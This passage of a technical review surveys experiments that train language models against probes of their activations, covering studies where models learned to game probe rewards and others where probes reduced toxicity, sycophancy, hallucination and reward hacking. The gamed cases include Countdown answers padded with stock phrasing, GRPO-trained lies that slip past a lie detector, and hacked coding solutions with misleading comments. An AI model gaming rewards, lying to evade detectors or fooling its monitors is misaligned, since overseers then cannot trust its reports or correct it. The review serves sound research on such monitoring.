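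The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main example, sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the network had never seen. The other tasks gave the same pattern:

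| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy in the first row but very little for gender. The adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% in every case, so it didn't show how much remained. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn the main task. A larger adversary didn't help on race.

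Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that several representations can reduce the adversary to guessing, and some of them still contain the unwanted attribute. If one of these gives the main task a wider margin, training will produce that one. The networks in the 2018 study were tiny by current standards, and both the adversary and the new classifier were nonlinear, so the exact percentages may not apply to linear probes on language models. But a frozen probe, unlike the adversary, can't adapt as the representation changes.

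### Three outcomes with the same probe loss

Training can lower the probe loss in three ways. The model may become less toxic, as the developer intended. It may write the same toxic replies with activations that the probe misreads, which is a representation shift. Or it may write different replies that are still toxic but get a good probe score, such as polite insults, which is text-level gaming. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for deception. A model trained against a deception detector may be honest, or it may still deceive and evade the detector by changing either its activations or its text.

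Two observations can tell these apart. The first is a judgement of the behaviour that doesn't use the probe, for example from people who read the replies. The second is the score that the original probe gives when the original model, saved before training, reads the new replies:

| Outcome | Independent judgement | Original probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | Fewer toxic replies | Low score |
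| Representation shift | As toxic as before | High score |
| Text-level gaming | As toxic as before | Low score |

If the probe still gives the new replies a high score when it reads the original model's activations, which training hasn't changed, then the low score on the trained model comes from a change in representation. If the score is low on both models but readers still find the replies toxic, the wording misleads the probe. Real training runs can mix both effects with a real drop in toxicity, so a developer would need to look at individual replies as well as average scores.

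A fresh probe shows whether the trained model still represents toxicity linearly, which a model can do whether or not it writes toxic replies. If the fresh probe has high AUROC and the frozen one fails, that is good evidence that the representation shifted, but it doesn't show that the behaviour stayed the same. If both fail, the model may have lost the concept or may have encoded it nonlinearly.

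Toxicity is easy to judge independently because readers can see it in the text. To judge deception, a developer needs questions with known answers and evidence that the model can answer them correctly. When nobody can check the answers, there is no independent judgement, and a low score from both models could mean either that the answers are honest or that the model has learned to lie in wording that scores low on the probe.

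## Experiments in which the probe score and the behaviour came apart

Researchers can show that a probe score no longer tracks the behaviour only if they measure the behaviour without the probe. Two studies do this. The first uses a short program to check the model's arithmetic. The second includes the relevant facts in each prompt, so a judge can see whether the answer contradicts them. Neither study passes a gradient through the probe. The score affects training only as a number or label attached to a finished answer, and in both studies the model learned to write text that scored well.

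### A correctness probe as the only reward

In a Stanford course project from June 2026, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the number puzzle Countdown with ordinary reinforcement learning. A checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else. They then fitted their end-of-reasoning correctness probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.98, to the trained model.

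The probe was good at choosing between finished answers. The model solved 54.9% of the puzzles with a single attempt and 67.0% when the probe picked the best of 16 attempts.

Next, the researchers made the probe's probability of "correct" the whole reward. A copy of the model, updated each round with the latest weights, computed the activations for the probe. They logged the checker's verdicts but did not use them in training. One run started from the checker-trained model and the other from an earlier version trained only on worked examples.

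| Step | First run: probe | First run: checker | Second run: probe | Second run: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the probe score rose for about 30 steps without much harm to the checker's score, and then the two quickly diverged. In the second run, they diverged from the start. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to having fitted the probe to a different version of the model from the one they began training. But probes moved between the two versions kept an AUROC of at least 0.95, so a poorer ranking of answers can't explain much of the difference. The second model also solved fewer puzzles before training, so it may have had more to gain from looking correct.

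The project calls the checker columns accuracy, but they seem to include the 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers, so they probably understate how far accuracy fell. In a separate evaluation that counted only the first answer in each response, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the logged divergence at the end of the first run was 0.37, so the penalty was about 0.0004, while the reward had risen by 0.54. If 0.37 is an average per token, the total penalty for a 300-token answer would still have been only 0.11.

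The task also made gaming likely. A model with half a billion weights can't solve every Countdown puzzle, even when training rewards it for doing so. On a puzzle beyond its ability, the only way to raise the score is to produce a wrong answer that the probe classifies as correct. Honesty is different because a model that knows a fact can always state it. The collapse is therefore stronger evidence about probes for competence than about probes for deception.

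### Structured phrasing without correct arithmetic

To find out what the model had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy compared 8,000 responses from the checker-trained model with 8,000 from the end of the second run. They counted seven kinds of stock phrasing in the reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification phrases like "this works".

| Measure | Checker-trained model | After the second probe-reward run |
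|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of phrasing markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Responses with at least 3 markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong responses with at least 3 markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the checker-trained model's responses, structured phrasing was correlated with correct arithmetic. The probe learned from those responses, without a balanced set of correct answers that lacked the phrasing and wrong answers that used it. After reinforcement learning, every response used the phrasing, but the arithmetic was worse.

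In one puzzle, the goal was to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46. The checker-trained model correctly answered 97 − 46 + 11. The model from the second run opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. On another puzzle, with a target of 25, it used all four numbers legally but got 84.

The fall in the correlation is only weak evidence of a separation, because once every response has at least three markers and only 7.7% are correct, neither quantity varies much, and a high correlation would be surprising whatever the model had learned. The rise from 12.5% to 100% among wrong responses shows the separation more directly. The two columns come from sibling models rather than from the start and end of one run, because the second run began before any checker training. The comparison therefore shows how far the responses had moved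 from those on which the researchers fitted the probe.

The activations also contained information beyond the phrasing. Many of the checker-trained model's responses gave more than one answer, and in 490 of them the model replaced a correct equation with a wrong one. A second probe, fitted at the start of each answer, gave the correct equation an average probability of 0.86 and its wrong replacement 0.15. The reasoning before the two answers was the same, so this probe must have picked up something about the equations themselves. A probe can track the intended property on ordinary text and still give high scores to the unusual text a model produces after training.

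Yeung and Ramaswamy infer that the phrasing raised the score, because the two rose together. Adding the phrases to wrong answers and changing nothing else would test this directly. Work on other concepts makes their explanation plausible. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the AUROC of probes fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers filtered out text that gave a behaviour away, such as a system prompt that asked for it or reasoning that mentioned it. The researchers also trained models to sandbag (underperform on purpose) without mentioning it. The probe's AUROC on these models was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

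The first run's model ended up writing many answers in each response, while the second run's model committed early to one. Both reached a probe score of about 0.99, so a developer who had blocked one habit might still have encountered the other.

The project attributes the failure to giving the model "gradient access" to the probe, but the probe was detached, and its score only scaled the policy gradient. Detaching the probe did not delay the failure for long, since the first run broke down within 40 steps and the second within 20. Stock phrasing was already common in wrong answers, so reinforcement learning did not depend on a one-in-10,000 accident. Defenders of detached probes were right that the change would show in the text. Anyone who read a few dozen responses would have noticed the identical openings, and checking the sums would have shown that they were wrong.

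Some of the rise in the score could also have come from representation shift, because the copy that supplied the activations changed along with the model. Scoring the final responses with the starting model would have separated this shift from the effect of the wording.

### Steering before and after the probe reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction influenced the model's answers. At the end of the reasoning, they added a vector along this direction to the layer-16 activation and let the model continue. A strength of 1 means the added vector was as long as an average activation. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length. They ran the test on 97 partial responses from the checker-trained model, then repeated it on the model from the end of the first run.

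| Strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Without steering, accuracy was 57.7% before training with the probe reward and 23.7% afterward. In the first half of the table, the direction predicted correctness almost perfectly, but steering along it helped no more than steering in a random direction. This fits the distinction between decoding a concept and using it. It is unsurprising for a concept like correctness, because an activation that represents "this answer is right" does not contain the right equation, and by the end of the reasoning the model has already written down most of what it will use.

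The researchers read the second half as a sign that training had turned the probe's direction into a partial cause of correct answers. At strength 1, steering along that direction gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along a random direction, compared with a range of −7 to +2 points before training. Steering along a control direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been used in the reward, gave an accuracy 1.5 points lower than the random direction.

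This evidence is weak. With about 100 responses per condition, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about six points, assuming independent samples. The earlier range comes from three comparisons and isn't a confidence interval. Most of the 8.3-point gap comes from the random vector, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%. The probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 before training. At strength 2, the probe's direction did worse than the random one. The findings that accuracy fell and the phrasing spread come from thousands of responses and don't depend on this test.

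### Other internal rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Studies from 2026 found the same pattern with rewards computed from the model's own outputs, without a probe. One such reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. With a two-word vocabulary, self-certainty would be 0 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5, and 0.51 if it gave them 0.9 and 0.1.

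*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports training three models with average self-certainty as the only reward. All three became more accurate at first and then deteriorated. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares several internal rewards, including majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common answer to the same question. Early in training, majority voting did at least as well on three benchmarks as rewarding correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Rewarding an answer for its probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. The paper found that accuracy rose and then fell in many settings, and suggests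 that this may be a basic limit of such rewards rather than an engineering problem.

The first Countdown run fits this pattern, although its early gain was only one point on the checker's scale. A short trial of a probe reward could therefore look harmless or even helpful. A developer who didn't measure accuracy separately would have no obvious reason to stop at step 20 instead of step 99.

A much smaller study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, used internal features of Octo, a robot-control model, to choose between candidate actions, without training the model. The chosen actions scored far higher on this internal reward than random ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. Four episodes are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

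### A lie detector that labels preferences

Cundy and Gleave used a probe less directly. They consider a developer with two kinds of human rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive raters can recognise lies but cost too much to check every answer. The developer trains a lie detector on some of the expensive raters' labels, then sends those raters only the answers it flags.

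The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 prompts. Each prompt gives an assistant several facts and a question, and is paired with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The study counts an answer as deceptive only if the prompt directly contradicts it.

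The detector is a last-token linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fitted it on 5% of the data, where it had the true labels, and used it to label the rest. No human raters took part in this step. A fixed rule gave each answer a reward:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

For each pair, the researchers then drew a preferred answer at random, with odds that depended on the difference in reward. By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time, although the paper reports 5% for detected lies.

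The best policy under these rewards is to tell lies that the detector misses, because they earn 2, while the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. A model that lied without regard to the detector would earn $2-3t$ on average, where $t$ is the detector's true positive rate. This is less than the truth earns whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a true positive rate of 80%, it is −0.4. So if a model trained with a reasonably sensitive detector still lies most of the time, it has probably learned which lies the detector misses.

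### Sensitivity, training method and KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave trained some models on these labels with DPO and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight here), and training favours those that score above the group's average. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the labelled pairs. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive, and it agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

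| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The rates for the trained models come from 100 prompts each. Across the full set of runs, the results of GRPO training changed abruptly with the detector's sensitivity. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed almost all of these. With a sensitive detector, the trained model was more honest than the original Llama, even though undetected lies still earned the highest reward.

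With DPO, the change was gradual and deception stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, with one pair per prompt, so the model never gets feedback on lies it generates during training. GRPO samples eight new answers at a time and reinforces those the reward model scores highly, so the model can find a kind of lie that scores well and repeat it. DPO's advantage here comes from its limited exploration, which also tends to make it the weaker method for ordinary post-training.

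The honest result with GRPO may depend partly on an imperfect reward model. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the data contain few examples from which the reward model can learn what undetected lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training another reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences. Using it generally led to more deception with the same detector, and GRPO then produced a mostly honest model only when the detector's true positive rate was above roughly 75%, compared with about 60% before. A more capable reward model might need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection, so the range of true positive rates that leads to honesty could shrink as models improve. But probes also did better on larger models, with AUROCs rising from 0.981 at 1 billion weights to 0.995 at 70 billion. GRPO runs on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights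 showed no clear trend.

A stronger KL penalty also made models more honest. At a true positive rate of around 70%, about 90% of the GRPO-trained model's answers were undetected lies when the coefficient was below 0.05, and raising the coefficient brought deception down towards zero. At a true positive rate of around 90%, the coefficient mattered much less. The penalty worked because it kept the model close to a reference model that rarely lied, and it would not have helped if the reference had been dishonest.

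The weakest penalty in the lie-detector study had a coefficient of 0.001, the same as in the Countdown runs, and produced a similar result. Every answer opened with "Responding with caution" in brackets, continued with "Initial reports suggest", and then gave a vague phrase about the facts in the prompt. The two studies measure reward and divergence differently, so the matching coefficients may be a coincidence, but in both cases a model with little penalty for diverging from its reference ended up using stock phrasing. At the lie-detector study's default coefficient of 0.1, the answers were fluent and varied, so evasion would be harder to spot by reading.

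### The detector's threshold

The detector used activations only from the original Llama, not the model in training, so the trained model evaded it through the text it produced. Cundy and Gleave also found that the detector relied partly on how an answer was phrased.

Nearly all of the deceptive GRPO model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. This is consistent with the reward, which gave a lie just below the threshold the same 2 points as one far below it and so did not push scores any lower, much as a hinge loss stops pushing at its margin. The Countdown reward was the probe's probability itself, so higher scores kept earning more reward until nearly all of them were 0.99. Converting a score into a yes-or-no label may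 therefore leave evidence that a continuous reward would train away.

Using the stricter threshold from the start would have been a different experiment, because training would have optimised the model against that threshold. The results by true positive rate suggest that this would often have worked. Allowing the detector to flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised its true positive rate from about 68% to about 91%, which moves GRPO from the edge of the deceptive range to well inside the honest one. The probe's AUROC was 0.993 in both cases, so the developer could not have predicted from it alone whether training would produce an honest model or a lying one.

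False alarms did no harm in the main experiments, because an expensive rater checked the flagged answers and truthful ones still earned a reward of 1. A developer who uses a probe as a penalty usually has no such rater. In a preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave gave every flagged answer −1, true or not. The results were similar to those of the main experiments up to a true positive rate of about 90%. Above that, deception rose again, and one model trained with a detector at a 95% true positive rate lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that punishing truthful answers for their wording may have given the reward model extra information about what the detector flags. The safest setting in the main experiments might therefore be less safe when a probe is used as a plain penalty.

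The study also rewards the model directly for successful lies, so it is a severe test. Taufeeque and colleagues later used a coding task in which cheating arises naturally, and again found that the model could become honest or learn to evade the detector. A strong KL penalty and a strong detector penalty favoured honesty.

### What a gradient through the probe could change

Both studies used a single layer of a fairly small model, and in both the probe scored text the model had written. The Countdown model could make its sums worse because nothing else in the objective rewarded correct ones. The lie-detector study gave its highest reward to the behaviour the detector was supposed to prevent. These conditions make gaming likely, but the sensitive-detector runs show that it isn't inevitable.

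Neither study tests a differentiable probe loss, or a weighted sum of such losses over several layers of a large model. Training on such a loss could fail faster and leave no sign in the text. Using several layers might make the loss harder to game, or the model might only need to shift its activations in each layer. Training on fixed answers would also remove the search through new wording that made GRPO so effective at finding undetected lies.

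The frozen-probe runs by Libon and colleagues are closer to this case. The downward shift in scores eventually moved all the harmful answers across the probe's fixed boundary, and the probe flagged none of them. But the activations of harmful and harmless answers stayed apart, so a newly trained probe could have separated them.

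## Experiments in which training on a probe improved behaviour

Probes have also helped to reduce sycophancy, toxic replies, invented facts and cheating on programming tasks. The evidence varies in quality. The programming experiments run the model's code to test it. The others grade answers with a classifier or a second language model, and in the toxicity and hallucination studies, the labels used to fit the probe came from the same grader. Only the toxicity study passed a gradient through the probe, and the probe made little difference in that study.

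### Choosing less sycophantic feedback

Papadatos and Freedman used their probe only to choose between finished answers. They asked OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, for feedback on 300 poems. Each poem was tested with the user claiming to like it, claiming to dislike it, and giving no opinion. GPT-4 then judged which feedback was more positive. If the feedback was more positive than the no-opinion version for 80% of poems when the user claimed to like them, and for 20% when the user claimed to dislike them, the difference, which they call the positivity gap, would be 60 points. The gap would be 100 points for a model that always matched the user's opinion and near zero for one that ignored it.

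The model wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and the answer scored highest by a reward model called UltraRM was selected. With the plain reward, the gap grew as the number of answers rose, so the reward model was favouring flattery. Papadatos and Freedman then subtracted the probe's score, weighted by their 0.75 rule, from the reward, and the gap shrank. Their probe used the reward model's own activations as input, so those activations contained usable information about sycophancy even though the reward favoured it.

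Picking one answer out of 32 is a mild form of optimisation, because it can make an answer at most 32 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The positivity gap also measures only whether the tone of the feedback follows the user's opinion, so a model that praised every poem equally would have a gap of zero even though its feedback would be useless to the poet.

### A toxicity probe as a loss and as a source of labels

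Wehner and Fritz tried toxicity probes in two kinds of training. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes toxic replies. After training, they gave each model 100 toxic comments and counted the replies that a text classifier rated as toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies before | Toxic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no probe | 22% | 38% |
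| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a probe loss | 22% | 35% |
| Preference pairs labelled by the text classifier | 23% | 11% |
| Preference pairs labelled by one probe | 23% | 14% |
| Preference pairs labelled by ten probes | 23% | 15% |

Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate by 16 points, to 38%. With the frozen probe at layer 20 added as a loss term, the rate was 35%. Each rate was measured on 100 prompts, so the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and the probe loss may have had no effect. In their comparison of penalty weights, Wehner and Fritz report 40% instead of 38% for fine-tuning without the probe, a discrepancy almost as large as the difference between training with and without the probe.

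The preference results look better, though each also comes from a single run. Labels from one probe lowered toxicity by 9 points, with a standard error of about 5. Labels from the text classifier lowered it by 12 points, but the classifier had an advantage because it had also labelled the probe's training data and graded the results. Wehner and Fritz did not expect the probe to outperform the classifier, since toxicity is easy to see in the text, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. Training seems to have preserved general language ability, as the preference-trained models all predicted Wikipedia text about equally well.

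The rest of the objective may explain much of the difference between the two uses. The probe loss opposed the main loss in the fine-tuning runs, whereas nothing in the preference runs rewarded toxicity, and harmless replies were easy to find. If each reply had a 23% chance of being toxic, all five replies to a prompt would be toxic less than once in 1,000 prompts. But the two set-ups also differ in their data and in whether a gradient passes through the probe, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

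### Rewards for correcting invented facts

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own hallucinations, or false claims stated as fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label claims in long answers as supported or false, and the researchers fitted attention probes to these labels. One probe located each claim, and another estimated whether it was false, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model wrote a short passage in a separate conversation that maintained, retracted or corrected it. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, supplied the training reward. They were applied to the frozen base model's activations as it processed the passage.

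After 360 training steps, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. The system includes the probes and chooses the best of 32 proposed passages for each flagged claim, so the 58% is not the effect of the new weights alone. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the result breaks down as follows:

| Outcome | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model no longer makes them | 10 |
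| Prevented by leaving earlier corrections in the answer | 35 |
| Resolved by the corrections and retractions themselves, on balance | 13 |
| Remaining | 42 |

The largest part of the reduction comes from context. The system inserts each correction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there. With "actually, let me check that" and a correction in its context, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Even without training, the original model hallucinated about 31% less when it had the same monitoring probes and its own corrections were left in the text. Training and the choice among 32 passages therefore added about 27 points. Without probes or corrections, the trained model achieved only the 10-point reduction in the first row.

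A model could also hallucinate less by making fewer claims. Prasad and colleagues counted an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer for the trained model on its own and 63.6 for the original, so this doesn't explain the 10-point reduction. With corrections left in the text, the average fell to 59.1. If the share of false claims had stayed the same, that drop would have removed about 7% of the hallucinations, so making fewer claims accounts for a small part of the total reduction.

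Other abilities changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on the other nine benchmarks moved by at most one point. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

The method's main attraction is its low cost. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The comparison covers only the rewards, not the Gemini labels the researchers needed to fit the probes.

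The most serious weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly marks a certain kind of true claim as false, the probes learn the mistake, training rewards the model for retracting such claims, and the evaluation counts each retraction as a success. The researchers audited labels by hand but did not use a second, independent grader for the main result. The monitoring probes also make mistakes. When the system inserted corrections into the answer, 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were not hallucinations by Gemini's standard, and the probes missed 44% of the hallucinations.

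### A probe penalty on programming tasks

In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests. The model earned 3 points for passing whichever tests ran and another 0.5 for correctly formatted code.

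The original model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and by the end of training it was exploiting it on 79% of the test problems. Some of its fake tests did nothing, and others checked only the examples in the problem statement.

The researchers fitted a linear probe at layer 34 to tell hacks from other answers, and it had an AUROC of 0.99. If the probe flagged an answer during training, the model lost 3 points, the same amount as the reward for passing the tests. The model didn't learn to hack in any of the three runs with this penalty, and at most three of the roughly 51,000 answers in each run were hacks.

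For comparison, *Steering RL Training* simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping a random tenth of the true labels. One of the simulated monitor's three runs learned to hack, while none of the probe's three did, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Because hacks were so rare in the probe's runs, nearly all its errors must have been false alarms. The paper suggests that the probe may have been detecting precursors of hacking, which would stop the model before it found the loophole. The result could also be luck, since three runs would all come out clean 30% of the time if each had a one-in-three chance of learning to hack.

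The post also tests screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the weight update instead of penalising them. One of the three runs that used the probe this way learned to hack, and it showed signs of evasion. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to compare 500 hacks that the probe caught late in this run with 500 that it missed. The missed hacks had more and longer code comments, more expressions of doubt, and more comments that misdescribed the code. The same features had also become more common between the start and the end of the run. (One passage of *Steering RL Training* attributes these signs to a penalty run, but no run with the probe penalty hacked, and the appendix describes a screening run.)

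This is weak evidence that the model learned to evade the probe, because nobody added or removed comments to see whether that changed the probe's score. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the failure. As the probe became less accurate, it flagged more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed had a large influence on each update.

The result also depends on knowing the loophole in advance, because the researchers fitted the probe on hacks from models that had already learned to hack. A developer with such examples could usually fix the test function instead.

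### More runs and a less specific probe

Eleven months later, the same researchers repeated the programming experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), with ten runs per condition and 400 steps instead of 200. The model learned to hack in most runs with a basic probe penalty. This probe had been trained on other datasets to detect deception, which is more realistic for a developer who doesn't know the loophole. It was also much less accurate on the programming task, with an AUROC of 0.84, and caught only about half of the hacks in a test before training.

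The 2026 probe used attention and a small neural network. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues had found that logistic probes on the last token or on mean activations were very sensitive to answer length, and that the model easily evaded them as its answers grew longer. A last-token linear probe may therefore be unreliable on long answers, even if its AUROC is high at the start.

The comparison with random errors also came out differently with ten runs, as simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking as well as or better than the real probe. A model can learn which hacks a real probe tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern to learn. The 2025 probe may have avoided this problem because its training data came from the task itself.

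Wong and colleagues also tested this kind of probe. They fitted a probe to hacks from three runs without a penalty, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The model did not learn to hack in any of the repeats. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs that used the training problems in a different order. But in the new runs, the probe's score for the same answer was on average 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. In the three repeated runs, this difference was zero.

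Representation shift can happen even when behaviour stays good and the probe is detached. The proof about detached probes doesn't rule this out, because updates that change the text can also change the activations. In the runs with the basic probe, the model first wrote hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original activations. The activations shifted only after hacking had become common, which is consistent with the shift being a side effect of reinforcing the missed hacks.

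### Checks that read only the text

A probe is worth using only if it improves on a check of the text. In the small arithmetic task where reinforcement learning produced only lazy hacks, it didn't. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998, but the model was copying a wrong number from the prompt, and comparing its answer with that number caught every hack. The programming loophole has a similar weakness, because a hack has to define a function called run_tests() and a simple text search would find every candidate.

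*Steering RL Training* also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge that read the answers. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty also protected against hacking. The model learned less about programming than it did with the probe, probably because the judge penalised so many honest answers.

Wong and colleagues compared probes and judges on two further tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, and it earned partial credit for agreeing with a wrong one. In the second, it wrote short biographies, and the reward weighted detail so heavily that inventing facts raised the model's score. A basic probe penalty did not help in either task. The researchers then made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, used the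 probe for screening, and switched to a more capable judge. The table gives the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, relative to training without a monitor.

| Task | Improved probe set-up | Improved judge set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

On the medical questions, both methods reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this with an AUROC of only 0.65. In a test before training, at the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 1.2 points lower than without a monitor. Part of the improvement came from the easier training questions.

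On the biographies, the probe detected only about 30% of the invented detail that emerged during training. Wikipedia supported 11% of claims with the improved probe, the same as with no monitor, and 32% with the improved judge. The judges were models with hundreds of billions of weights, so they may have contained more information about the people in the biographies than a model with 4 billion weights.

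The hallucination study has the best evidence that a probe can beat a text check. Prasad and colleagues took up to 256 proposed corrections for each hallucination from the original Gemma model. They chose the best one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 proposals, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations contained information about correction quality that was missing from its ratings. The study's stronger text check, Gemini with web search, was too expensive to use as a reward.

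### When an honest answer is within reach

In the successful experiments, the model could usually find a good answer without evading the probe. A batch of 32 comments on a poem will often include a frank one, and most replies to a toxic comment were already harmless. A model that doesn't know the correct fact can still retract a false claim. Prasad and colleagues expected retractions to be easier to learn than corrections, so they added a term that aimed for 60% corrections to help the model learn both. In the Countdown experiment, by contrast, the model often could not solve the puzzle, and the reward gave it no incentive to try.

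The programming rewards show how much this matters. Suppose a monitor catches nine hacks in ten and wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, and each flag costs 3 points. A hack earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if not, for an average of 0.8. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$0.5 + 3q - 0.3 = 0.2 + 3q.$$

Honest attempts and hacks earn the same average reward when $q$ is 20%. At 35%, which Wong and colleagues give as the typical success rate when hacking starts to spread, honest attempts earn 1.25 and are clearly better. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hacking still earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. A larger penalty would help. If each flag deducted 4 points, the average hack would earn −0.1, though honest answers flagged by mistake would also lose more points.

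Wong and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty. Without a monitor, every run learned to hack on their standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs learned to hack, and those runs started about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a probe or a judge. This is better evidence than a comparison between studies, because the model, the loophole and the reward were the same.

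Short training may also have helped. Papadatos and Freedman did no training, Wehner and Fritz made a single pass through their data in the fine-tuning runs, and the successful reinforcement learning runs lasted between 200 and 400 steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that their model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation. But the number of steps explains little by itself. The Countdown model broke down within 40 steps, and hacking and programming performance hardly changed when Wong and colleagues extended their runs on the easier programming problems from 400 to 800 steps.

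## Ways to limit gaming and to check for it afterwards

A model can game a probe by changing the text it writes or the activations that produce that text. Most safeguards limit only one of these, so a developer needs to know which one a safeguard covers and check for the other after training.

### What a KL penalty makes expensive

A KL penalty acts on the text, because wording that the reference model would rarely produce improves the objective only if its extra reward exceeds the penalty.

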